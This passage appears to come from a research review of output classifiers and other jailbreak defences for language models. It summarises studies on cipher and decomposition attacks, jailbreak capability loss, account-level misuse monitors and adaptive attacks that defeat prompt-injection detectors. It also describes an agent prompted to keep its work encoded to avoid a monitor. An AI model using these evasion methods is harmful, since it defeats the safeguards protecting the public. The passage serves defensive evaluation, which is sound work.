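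The experiments in the 2026 paper don't provide that evidence, because they show a weakness of small input filters, not the hidden outputs described in the theorem. Putting jailbreak prompts into simple codes raised the share that got past Llama Guard, a small filter, from 34% to between 66% and 88%. But in these attacks the model decodes the request and replies in ordinary language, which an output filter can read.

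### Why it helps to read the prompt

In the four-string example, the model has to learn which strings to swap, normally from the prompt. A filter that also reads the prompt can find the rule there, so the fourth premise no longer holds. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing result doesn't apply to filters that use both inputs and outputs.

Seeing the prompt doesn't help a filter if the model and the attacker already share a secret, for example because the attacker tampered with the model's training. Ball and colleagues proved that no efficient filter can then distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. This proof needs a weaker cryptographic assumption than time-lock puzzles.

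Anthropic had a more practical reason for moving to the exchange classifier, which it described in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues found that, besides using the innocent names for chemicals, attackers got models to answer in riddles and metaphors that made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers note that many other disguises, such as standard computer encodings, are recognisable without the prompt. An output-only classifier could in principle learn to catch those.

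The exchange classifier was also meant to help against requests scattered in fragments, because the model often reassembles them when it starts to answer. The result can look like the ciphers that the input classifier already blocks, so the researchers used that classifier on the whole exchange instead of training a new kind.

An exchange classifier receives the same prompt as the model it guards, but a small classifier may be unable to decode a prompt that the larger model understands. Anthropic fine-tuned a later version from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used it to guard the larger Opus 4. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

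The classifier can still block text that looks encoded, even if it can't decode it. This will sometimes block harmless text from programmers and people who enjoy puzzles, so the threat model's limit on false positives matters here too. This approach also doesn't work on riddles or on messages hidden in ordinary prose.

Another option is to read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's newer probes do. In its announcement of the system, Anthropic argued that activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the final output. A probe might detect a harmful answer that the model represents internally before disguising it. Both theorems concern filters outside the model, so they leave open whether this works. Glukhov and colleagues doubted that such methods could provide clear guarantees.

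### Does the disguise ruin the answer?

A developer could accept that some disguised answers will get through and argue that they won't be much use. Writing an encoded answer is difficult, so the model may make more mistakes, and the attacker may not notice them.

A jailbreak can succeed without producing anything useful, so the StrongREJECT judge, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), scores how much useful information a response gives. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues named the loss of quality in jailbroken responses the "jailbreak tax" and proposed a way to measure it. It's hard to check whether instructions for a bomb would work, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then jailbroke the models and counted the correct answers.

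The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal performance that the attack destroys:

1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ normal accuracy).

Nikolić and colleagues counted only successful jailbreaks, so refusals didn't raise the tax. Zhu and colleagues summarise the results for eight attacks, whose taxes ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Both attacks scattered the request through a longer prompt and disguised the output. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other, relative drops of about 56% and 34%.

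The real loss was probably greater than this, because the questions have four options and guessing scores about 25%. The model scored 49.2 points above guessing without an attack, 7.3 points above it under the first attack, and 24 points above it under the second. By that measure, the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 51%.

These results suggest that some disguises make a model nearly useless for difficult science. But neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the results don't show how much a model's performance drops with the riddles and substitutions that exchange classifiers are supposed to catch. The difference between the two attacks also worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce performance less.

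### How the tax shrinks in better models

Zhu and colleagues ran a much larger test with 28 jailbreaks collected from Anthropic's bounty programme, red teamers at the British and American governments' AI institutes, and academic papers. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role play or text meant to mislead a classifier. The researchers tried them on five benchmarks of harmless scientific questions, most of them about biology.

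For each jailbreak, the evaluation tested ten ways of asking the question, such as telling the model to decode everything before answering, and used the best score. This is a sensible way to represent an attacker who experiments. The normal score was also the best of the ten, so the comparison is fair.

The average tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. The table shows accuracy before and after jailbreaking, averaged over the 28 jailbreaks, and the tax calculated from those figures.

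| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Tax | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

Most of the 7.7% average tax for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios, which asks about multi-step laboratory procedures. Without it, the average would be about 3.5%. Judging by the scores, this benchmark appears to have only 33 questions, so one question changes a score by three percentage points. It's uncertain whether the high tax reflects a real weakness on longer problems.

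Even there, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak. It also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's normal scores on all five benchmarks. An attacker cares about how good the answer is, so a strong model that loses some of its ability to a jailbreak may still be more useful than a weaker model at full ability.

The trend seems to arise mainly because better models can read the codes. In the researchers' audit of GPQA answers, how well the models decoded was strongly correlated with how often they got the question right. Jailbreaks that made the prompt much longer generally had a higher tax. The tax was also higher on questions that require reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks.

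These figures may be too low for disguised outputs. The model only had to give a letter as its final answer, and some of the ten ways of asking called for that letter in plain text. Conveying one letter correctly is presumably much easier than conveying several pages of instructions in code.

### Which jailbreaks got past the classifier

Most of the 28 jailbreaks in the average don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues therefore applied each one to 25 harmful biology prompts and measured how often the deployed exchange classifier let the exchange through.

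Some complex ciphers got past the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third, so for these ciphers there is some support for the idea that disguise damages the answer. But an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers, and reduced ability by less than 5%. It adds text that misleads the classifier and leaves the question unchanged, so the model doesn't have to write in cipher.

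These rates count every exchange the classifier didn't block, which could include some refusals, but they still show that an attacker doesn't need a disguise that makes the model's task harder. Fooling the classifier more effectively also didn't seem to make the model's answers worse. Across 135 versions of the added text, there was almost no correlation between how well a version fooled the classifier and how much accuracy the model lost.

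### Longer tasks

A preliminary experiment with agents, which use tools and work through a task in many steps, suggests the opposite. Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks and decoded its outputs before grading, so the score measured what an attacker could use. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average. The same model lost only 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

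At first, the agent decoded its instructions and then did everything else in plain text, which a monitor would presumably have caught. The researchers had to give it examples of coded work and tell it to pass the code on to any other agents it started. Even then, it stayed in code for only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher.

That makes the 40% figure difficult to interpret. An agent that stayed in code throughout might do worse, but an attacker who spent longer adapting the jailbreaks might lose much less. The loss was 1.7% for one simple cipher and 75.6% for the worst jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also caused a much larger loss than it did on the multiple-choice questions, but Zhu and colleagues think its added text interfered with the task instructions, which an attacker could probably fix.

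Small losses in accuracy can also compound over a long task. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers, and each has an independent chance of being right equal to Opus 4.6's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.924<sup>10</sup>, or about 45%, without a jailbreak, and 0.873<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%, with one. A 6% relative loss of accuracy on each question therefore cuts the chance of success by more than 40%. With Haiku 4.5's scores, the chance is about 1.3% without a jailbreak and 0.008% with one.

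Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models and assumed that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. All four work at Anthropic, but their main conclusion makes the company's safeguards harder to defend, so it's unlikely to reflect a bias in the company's favour. They recommend that developers who argue a model is safe enough to release (a "safety case") shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model significantly less capable. A developer who wants to assume a loss of capability should first measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

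## What if the harm is assembled from several permitted outputs?

In the attacks described so far, the model wrote at least one harmful answer, even if it was in code. An attacker can also ask only for harmless answers and combine them afterwards. The output classifier can then classify every message correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

In the 2023 paper that contains their theorem about decoders, Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no disguise. They treat a forbidden text w as a set of pieces, e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>n</sub>, and a structure S that determines how the pieces fit together:

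w = S(e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>).

A user who knows S can request each piece in a separate conversation. The classifier judges one piece at a time, and S may exist only in the user's head. The paper's example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Ordinary backup software also encrypts files, so a classifier would be right to allow code that does this. The paper notes that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison someone.

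No classifier can block every possible piece, because the pieces could be single letters. In the theoretical worst case, a system that permits only two different outputs could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. But at eight bits per character, leaking a 3,000-character page would take 24,000 requests, and the model would have to follow instructions that an exchange classifier could read.

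Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker has to know the structure and which pieces to ask for. Someone who knows that much may not need the model, as when a decoder already contains the answer. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The question was harmless but part of a harmful plan. A search engine could have answered it, though, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT made the attack any more likely.

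### What a 99% detection rate leaves out

Suppose an output classifier detects 99% of harmful messages and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker needs 12 answers, each harmless on its own, to complete a plan and asks for each in a new conversation.

Only the false-positive rate applies to these answers, because the detection rate is measured on harmful messages. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the 12 is 1 − 0.999<sup>12</sup>, or about 1.2%. Raising the detection rate to 99.99% wouldn't change this.

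The classifier would have to flag 5.6% of harmless messages to interrupt half of such plans. A company that handles a million harmless messages a day would get 56,000 false alarms, and the attacker could presumably still reword the blocked question. If the plan needed 12 harmful answers instead, the chance of getting them all on the first try would be 0.01<sup>12</sup>, or practically zero.

### Measuring what the attacker learns

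Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose scoring an attack by how much the attacker learns, whether or not any single output was forbidden. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p<sub>1</sub> the probability afterwards. The leakage is

p<sub>1</sub> × ln(p<sub>1</sub> ÷ p<sub>0</sub>).

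If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea what the answer is.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from the WMDP dataset, keeping only those that the filter Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. A small language model acted as the attacker, and Llama Guard checked the inputs and outputs of a larger model. The attacker either split each question into harmless-looking parts, called a decomposition attack, or used PAIR, an automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites its prompt.

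With Mistral-7B as the attacker, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for PAIR. At those scores, an attacker who began with a one-in-four guess would end up about 81% confident in the correct answer with decomposition and 55% with PAIR. Llama Guard also raised fewer flags against decomposition, at 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On the chemistry questions, Mistral's advantage from decomposition could have been due to chance, but a second attacker model did significantly better with decomposition on both subjects.

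Brown and colleagues argue that WMDP is a poor test of misuse because leading models answer nearly all its questions when asked directly. They found that splitting up WMDP questions lowered accuracy. They built their own benchmark of fifty biology questions by generating new questions and keeping those that weak open models got wrong, well-guarded models refused, and strong models without such safeguards answered the same way.

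GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7%. Decomposition, in which a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B) split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, raised it to 50.6%.

But the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates how much GPT-5 helped. An attacker who gets only refusals can still guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. When Qwen did the whole task alone, including answering the parts, it scored about 30%, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 percentage points.

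### Combining a guarded model with an open one

How much the guarded model adds also depends on what else the attacker has. Brown and colleagues repeated the test, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with stronger open models.

| Attacker's open model | Score alone | Score with GPT-5's help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points |

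Llama scored low on its own partly because of refusals, which an attacker could probably train away. An attacker with Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5, even though GPT-5 provided the same kind of information. An evaluator who tests only with a weak open model will therefore overestimate how much the guarded model helps an attacker who has a better one.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied tasks with a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The adversary gives the difficult part to a guarded model and the rest to an open model. The guarded model never has to produce anything malicious, so even perfect refusal training wouldn't prevent this.

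One test had 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, but together they succeeded 42.7% of the time. Mistral 7B succeeded 24.3% of the time alone and 49.7% with Opus. Opus therefore added about 39 points for Llama and 25 for Mistral, although the Mistral pair was more dangerous. In another test, the task was to produce explicit images of people in unrealistic settings. Neither of the two image models succeeded more than 2% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 30% of the time.

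The study used GPT-4 to judge the code because having experts label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers struggled to tell whether the code was correct without a model's help. The jump from 3% to 43% is probably too large to come from judging errors alone. But Brown and colleagues later pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o didn't refuse the study's example tasks, so an attacker might not have needed to combine models.

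### Training another model on permitted answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight chemical-weapons tasks from the study by Sharma and colleagues. The answers made the open models better at chemistry, and an attacker could then ask those models for the forbidden information with no classifier in the way. The answers didn't contain that information, even taken together, so reviewing them all wouldn't reveal the harm, although this could in principle work in the earlier examples.

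The researchers measured how much of the gap between the open model and the stronger one the training closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (stronger model's score − score before).

For example, if training raises the open model's score from 2 to 3 and the stronger model scores 4.5, the training has closed 40% of the gap. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 38.8%. Training it on textbooks or on its own answers closed little or none of the gap, so the stronger model's answers helped more than the public information tested.

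They also tried Sharma and colleagues' classifier-guarded demonstration system. It refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, including one about the easiest and safest chemical to make, but they collected 4,035 permitted answers by asking about other subjects. Training a model on these answers closed 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for harmless chemistry answers from an unguarded model. The classifiers made the system nearly useless for ordinary chemistry but gave essentially no protection against this attack.

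Safeguards did help in a separate comparison. Training on harmful answers closed 50.9% of the gap, while training on harmless ones closed 33.7%, so restricting the attacker to harmless answers removed about a third of the gain. But training on harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than training on the older model's harmful answers did.

These percentages measure how close the open model came to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not whether anyone could make a weapon with its help. They also depend on an automated judge that compared each answer with reference answers and caught 50.9% of the mistakes the researchers had planted in good answers. The rubric method from Sharma and colleagues caught only 10.5%. It agreed with chemical-weapons experts about which of two answers was better 75% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would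 have agreed 72% of the time.

### Message, conversation, account or group of accounts

An evaluator who scores messages one at a time can't detect harm that arises only when someone combines them. The alternative is to score a larger unit, such as a conversation, an account or a group of accounts.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful goals, with each goal split into the same parts every time. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. An attack counted as successful if it achieved at least half the items on a rubric. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not meaningfully more vulnerable to separate conversations.

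Magnet, which tracks a whole account, caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that read each conversation separately caught 44.6%. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. A model records which components each conversation has supplied, and the system flags any account that has collected enough of them. Harmless conversations don't erase anything from the record, so an attacker can't easily hide by adding them. But Magnet can detect only the kinds of attack that the experts have listed, and the researchers didn't test attackers who used several accounts.

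False alarms are a serious problem at this level. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small share of harmless traffic. If half of the 336 cases in the Magnet test were attacks, the results imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. Suppose a company has a million users, 100 of whom are attackers. At the test's rates, Magnet would flag 75 attackers and about 36,000 innocent people. Staff could review these accounts before the company acted, but they would be reading the histories of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

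Some attackers spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they used to train their own models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might not stand out.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a monitor for attacks split across accounts. It groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine the suspicious groups. The researchers tested it on hacking tasks that one AI agent had divided among others. An ordinary monitor caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

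The new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, it caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks. The 1.47% rate is also about 15 times the refusal rate at which Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any of its harmful requests, which wouldn't necessarily stop the attacker from finishing.

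Each unit has defences that suit it, and the larger units require the company to know more about its users.

| Unit | Suitable defence | Cost in privacy | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Output classifier | Software reads each answer | A user loses one answer |
| Conversation | Classifier that reads the whole exchange | Software reads the earlier messages too | A user may lose a long piece of work |
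| Account | Record of what the user has obtained | The company stores and analyses a user's history | A user may lose access altogether |
| Group of accounts | Comparison across users, identity checks | The company links users' conversations and identities | Unconnected people with similar work may come under suspicion |

Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies to link the accounts in the distillation case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. It also introduced stronger verification for some kinds of account. Such checks make account-level defences more useful, because an attacker can't as easily get a clean record by opening a new account. They also make it harder for anyone to use a chatbot anonymously, including people with good reasons.

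### How much leakage should a developer accept?

A developer could reply that blocking every useful fragment would mean blocking ordinary science. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results support this. Their attack worked even though the guarded system refused nearly all their direct chemistry questions, and they conclude that stopping it would require blocking subjects such as the chemistry of soap or cheese.

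Glukhov and colleagues (2024) prove that any defence with a strict limit on leakage also limits what harmless users can learn, especially when their questions are close to the attacker's. They illustrate this trade-off with a defence that sometimes returns a blank answer at random. Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 0.5, and the developer wants to limit total leakage over ten independent answers to 0.5. Each answer may then leak only 0.05 on average, so the system can give a real answer only 10% of the time. A harmless user whose questions go through the same defence also gets a real answer only 10% of the time.

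Developers have to accept some leakage, because nobody would use a chatbot that returned blanks 90% of the time, but they should still measure it. They can compare what attackers achieve with the guarded model to what attackers achieve with textbooks and the best open models, and repeat the comparison when new models come out. They should also add up the leakage across all the answers an attacker can collect, since ten answers that each leak an acceptable amount may together leak far too much.

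Developers can also restrict some subjects to vetted users. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest this, though they admit it isn't a perfect solution. They found that training on answers about biology or inorganic chemistry closed less than 17% of the gap, so the restrictions might not have to cover all of science. A university chemist could probably get access easily, but a student or an amateur might not.

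## What is the attacker assumed to know and see?

An attacker who can read a classifier's score after every attempt knows whether the last change helped. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82 and the system blocks anything above 0.7, the attacker is getting closer. An attacker who sees only a refusal gets the same message both times. Evaluators must therefore decide what attackers see during the test and what they know about the defence beforehand.

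### Access and feedback

Nasr and colleagues, who attacked twelve defences, distinguish three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. At the middle level, the attacker can only send queries but sees scores, such as the model's probability for each possible token. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text or verdict.

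A system might show the attacker the output classifier's score, only whether it flagged the answer, or nothing about its decision. Hiding the decision completely is hard, because an attacker who receives a harmful answer knows that the classifier let it through. A system that passed flagged requests to a weaker model without telling the user would come close to hiding it.

Attackers can also have more access to the classifier than to the model. If a company keeps its chatbot's weights secret but guards the chatbot with a classifier that anyone can download, attackers can study the classifier on their own computers for as long as they like.

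Gao tested how much such access helps an attacker against HarmBench's classifier, which reads outputs. When Gao used the classifier's scores to search a fixed collection of wrappers for harmful answers, the verdict changed in only 1 of 15 cases. With the weights, Gao could calculate a short string to add to each answer, which changed the verdict in 21 of 30 cases. Access doesn't explain the whole difference, because the first attack was limited to the collection while the second could build any string. Gao also edited the answers directly, which an attacker can't do when a chatbot writes them.

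Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how much feedback from the model itself helps an attacker. They tested three kinds of attack, including jailbreaking, on seven models. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Seeing the token probabilities as well cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

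They also propose a formula. If each query leaks I bits of information about what the attacker wants to know, and the attacker will accept a probability ε of failing, the minimum number of queries is

log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) ÷ I.

For a 1% chance of failure, log<sub>2</sub>(100) is about 6.6, so an attacker would need about 660 queries at 0.01 bits each, or 66 at 0.1 bits each. This can't be a strict minimum, because a single query that fully answers a yes-or-no question leaks at most one bit, and the formula would still give a minimum of seven. The experiments support a looser version, in which doubling the leaked information roughly halves the number of queries, but only for attackers who changed their queries in response to what they saw. Attackers who had prepared their queries in advance did not use the extra feedback.

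Hiding a classifier's scores from attackers probably helps, but it doesn't stop every attack. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search would have been reduced to guesswork if it had learned only whether each attempt succeeded, so they had another model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. But the attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) got past Anthropic's classifiers and one of OpenAI's by learning only whether they had flagged each query.

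### Knowing about a defence without having access to it

An evaluation should state the attacker's knowledge and access separately, because an attacker can have one without the other. Someone who has read Anthropic's papers knows how its classifiers work but can't inspect them, while another attacker may have a copy of the filter that guards a chatbot without knowing that the chatbot uses it.

MELON, one of the twelve defences, shows how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design when access stays the same. It protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway. Without information about how MELON worked, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues beat it 76%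 of the time on one model. When they added full details of the paper and the code, the search succeeded 95% of the time, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

Participants in Nasr and colleagues' human competition didn't know whether any defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked.

General experience with jailbreaks is a third kind of knowledge, and it can matter more than the other two. Timm and colleagues built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The experts hadn't tailored their combinations to any model, so their advantage came from knowing what tends to work. No combination was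 universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a fixed set of attacks measures

When evaluators run a thousand published prompts against a defence, they learn what share of those prompts it stops. A larger collection makes this figure more precise, but the figure still measures only how well the defence stops attacks that people had already written, usually to beat some other system.

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. An adaptive test measures the best result one attacker achieved with the time and tools available. A more determined attacker might do better, so the measured success rate is a lower bound.

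A filter that stores the thousand published prompts and blocks only exact copies of them would have a 0% attack success rate on that fixed set, but anyone could get past it by changing one word.

A fixed set is still useful for finding failures. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that act on the prompt, used public prompts and assumed the attacker didn't know which defence was in place. It argues that a defence that fails against off-the-shelf attacks can't be considered robust against better ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) applies similar reasoning to detectors that read a model's internal activations, and acknowledges that an attacker who optimises against the detector is a stronger threat.

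That works because both studies were looking for weaknesses. A developer who ran the same tests and found no weakness would have learned much less. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses, and they say that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee a secure model.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including special prompts, extra training, detectors, and checks that depend on a secret. For most of these defences, the attack success rates first reported were near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate rose from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, and reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks.

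The researchers used four kinds of attack: calculations on a model's internals, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), an automated search in which a language model proposed changes, and manual attacks by people. They assumed a well-funded attacker because they wanted to test whether each defence worked rather than measure how hard it was to break.

Four of the defences were detectors, the type closest to output classifiers. The table shows their results when guarding an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completed.

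| Detector | Success of a known attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Protect AI's detector reduced ordinary task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

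On GPT-5 Mini, the known attack never worked, even without a detector, so a fixed test would have shown 0% attack success with every detector, regardless of the detector's quality. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no detector, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

These figures don't transfer directly to output classifiers for dangerous information. The detectors screened for prompt injections, and an injected instruction may be as ordinary as a request to send an email, which is harmful only because the user didn't want it sent. Detailed instructions for a weapon should be easier to recognise. The search also received each detector's confidence score, which an attacker may not be able to see when facing an output classifier. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, but only two of them against jailbreaks, and neither of those was a classifier.

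McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *STACK*. They built a pipeline of input and output classifiers that stopped a standard attack completely, but an attack they designed for such pipelines succeeded 71% of the time.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. People succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%.

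That comparison favors the human participants, because it counts a combination as a success if any of them succeeded on it. More than 500 people took part in the competition, though usually fewer than 500 tried any one combination, while the search ran only once. If a second run had an independent 69% chance on each combination, at least one of the two runs would succeed on about 90% of them. The two runs would probably fail on some of the same hard combinations, so the real gain would be smaller. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

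The success rate is also very different when measured per submission. Against PromptGuard, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. For five of the six models, a larger share succeeded with the detector in place than without it. A detector shouldn't help an attacker, so this probably reflects differences in who took part or how much practice they had.

The competition is good evidence that a person can break a defence that withstood an automated attack, but much weaker evidence about how a typical person compares with a program.

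### An attacker with ten tries

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested a much weaker attacker. The attacker was a small language model with up to ten tries at each of 300 harmful requests. It received only the replies that the defended system released and the information that each try had failed. It had no scores, no access to the weights and no description of the defence.

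They compared an undefended model with three defences. A self-reminder adds a note about safety after the user's message. Spotlighting marks the message as data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. The layered defence combines the two and adds a check on the output. The same model rereads its answer in a fresh context and withholds it if it seems harmful, so the model acts as its own output classifier.

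| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten tries | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Testing with fixed prompts can also mislead someone who only wants to choose between defences. On Llama, spotlighting and the self-reminder perform about equally well against fixed prompts, but the attacker with ten tries beats spotlighting almost twice as often as it beats the self-reminder.

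Without the output check, the layered defence would have let through 18.3% of the fixed prompts on Qwen, about twice the actual rate. But the whole defence also increased refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of the extra refusals came from the changes to the prompt rather than the output check.

The researchers tested how much the attacker learned from the replies by hiding them and repeating the attack on 100 of the requests to Qwen. The layered defence failed on 11 of these with fixed prompts, 41 when the attacker got ten tries without seeing any replies, and 48 when it could read them. Most of the increase therefore came from the repeated tries, and the difference between 41 and 48 could be due to chance.

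If every try had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten tries would succeed on 1 − 0.903<sup>10</sup>, or about 64%, of the requests. The actual figure is only 45%, presumably because some requests are much harder than others. Repeated tries alone could therefore explain the result, even if the attacker learned nothing.

This seems to conflict with Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that feedback can save hundreds of queries. But ten tries leave little chance to learn from feedback, and a small model may not use feedback well. Feedback probably matters more to an attacker with a better model and more tries.

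### Limiting the attacker by naturalness and computing cost

Researchers who study image classifiers often limit how much an attacker may change each picture. Text has no obvious equivalent. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing language models, notes that a realistic attacker can type almost anything. The toolkit instead records the number of queries, the time and the computation an attack uses, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of generating harmful answers with it.

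Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose limiting how unnatural the attacker's text can be. They count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large collection of text. They calculate a token's probability by dividing the number of times it follows the previous token by the number of times the previous token occurs.

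For any eight tokens in a row, they calculate the perplexity, which measures how surprising the seven pairs are:

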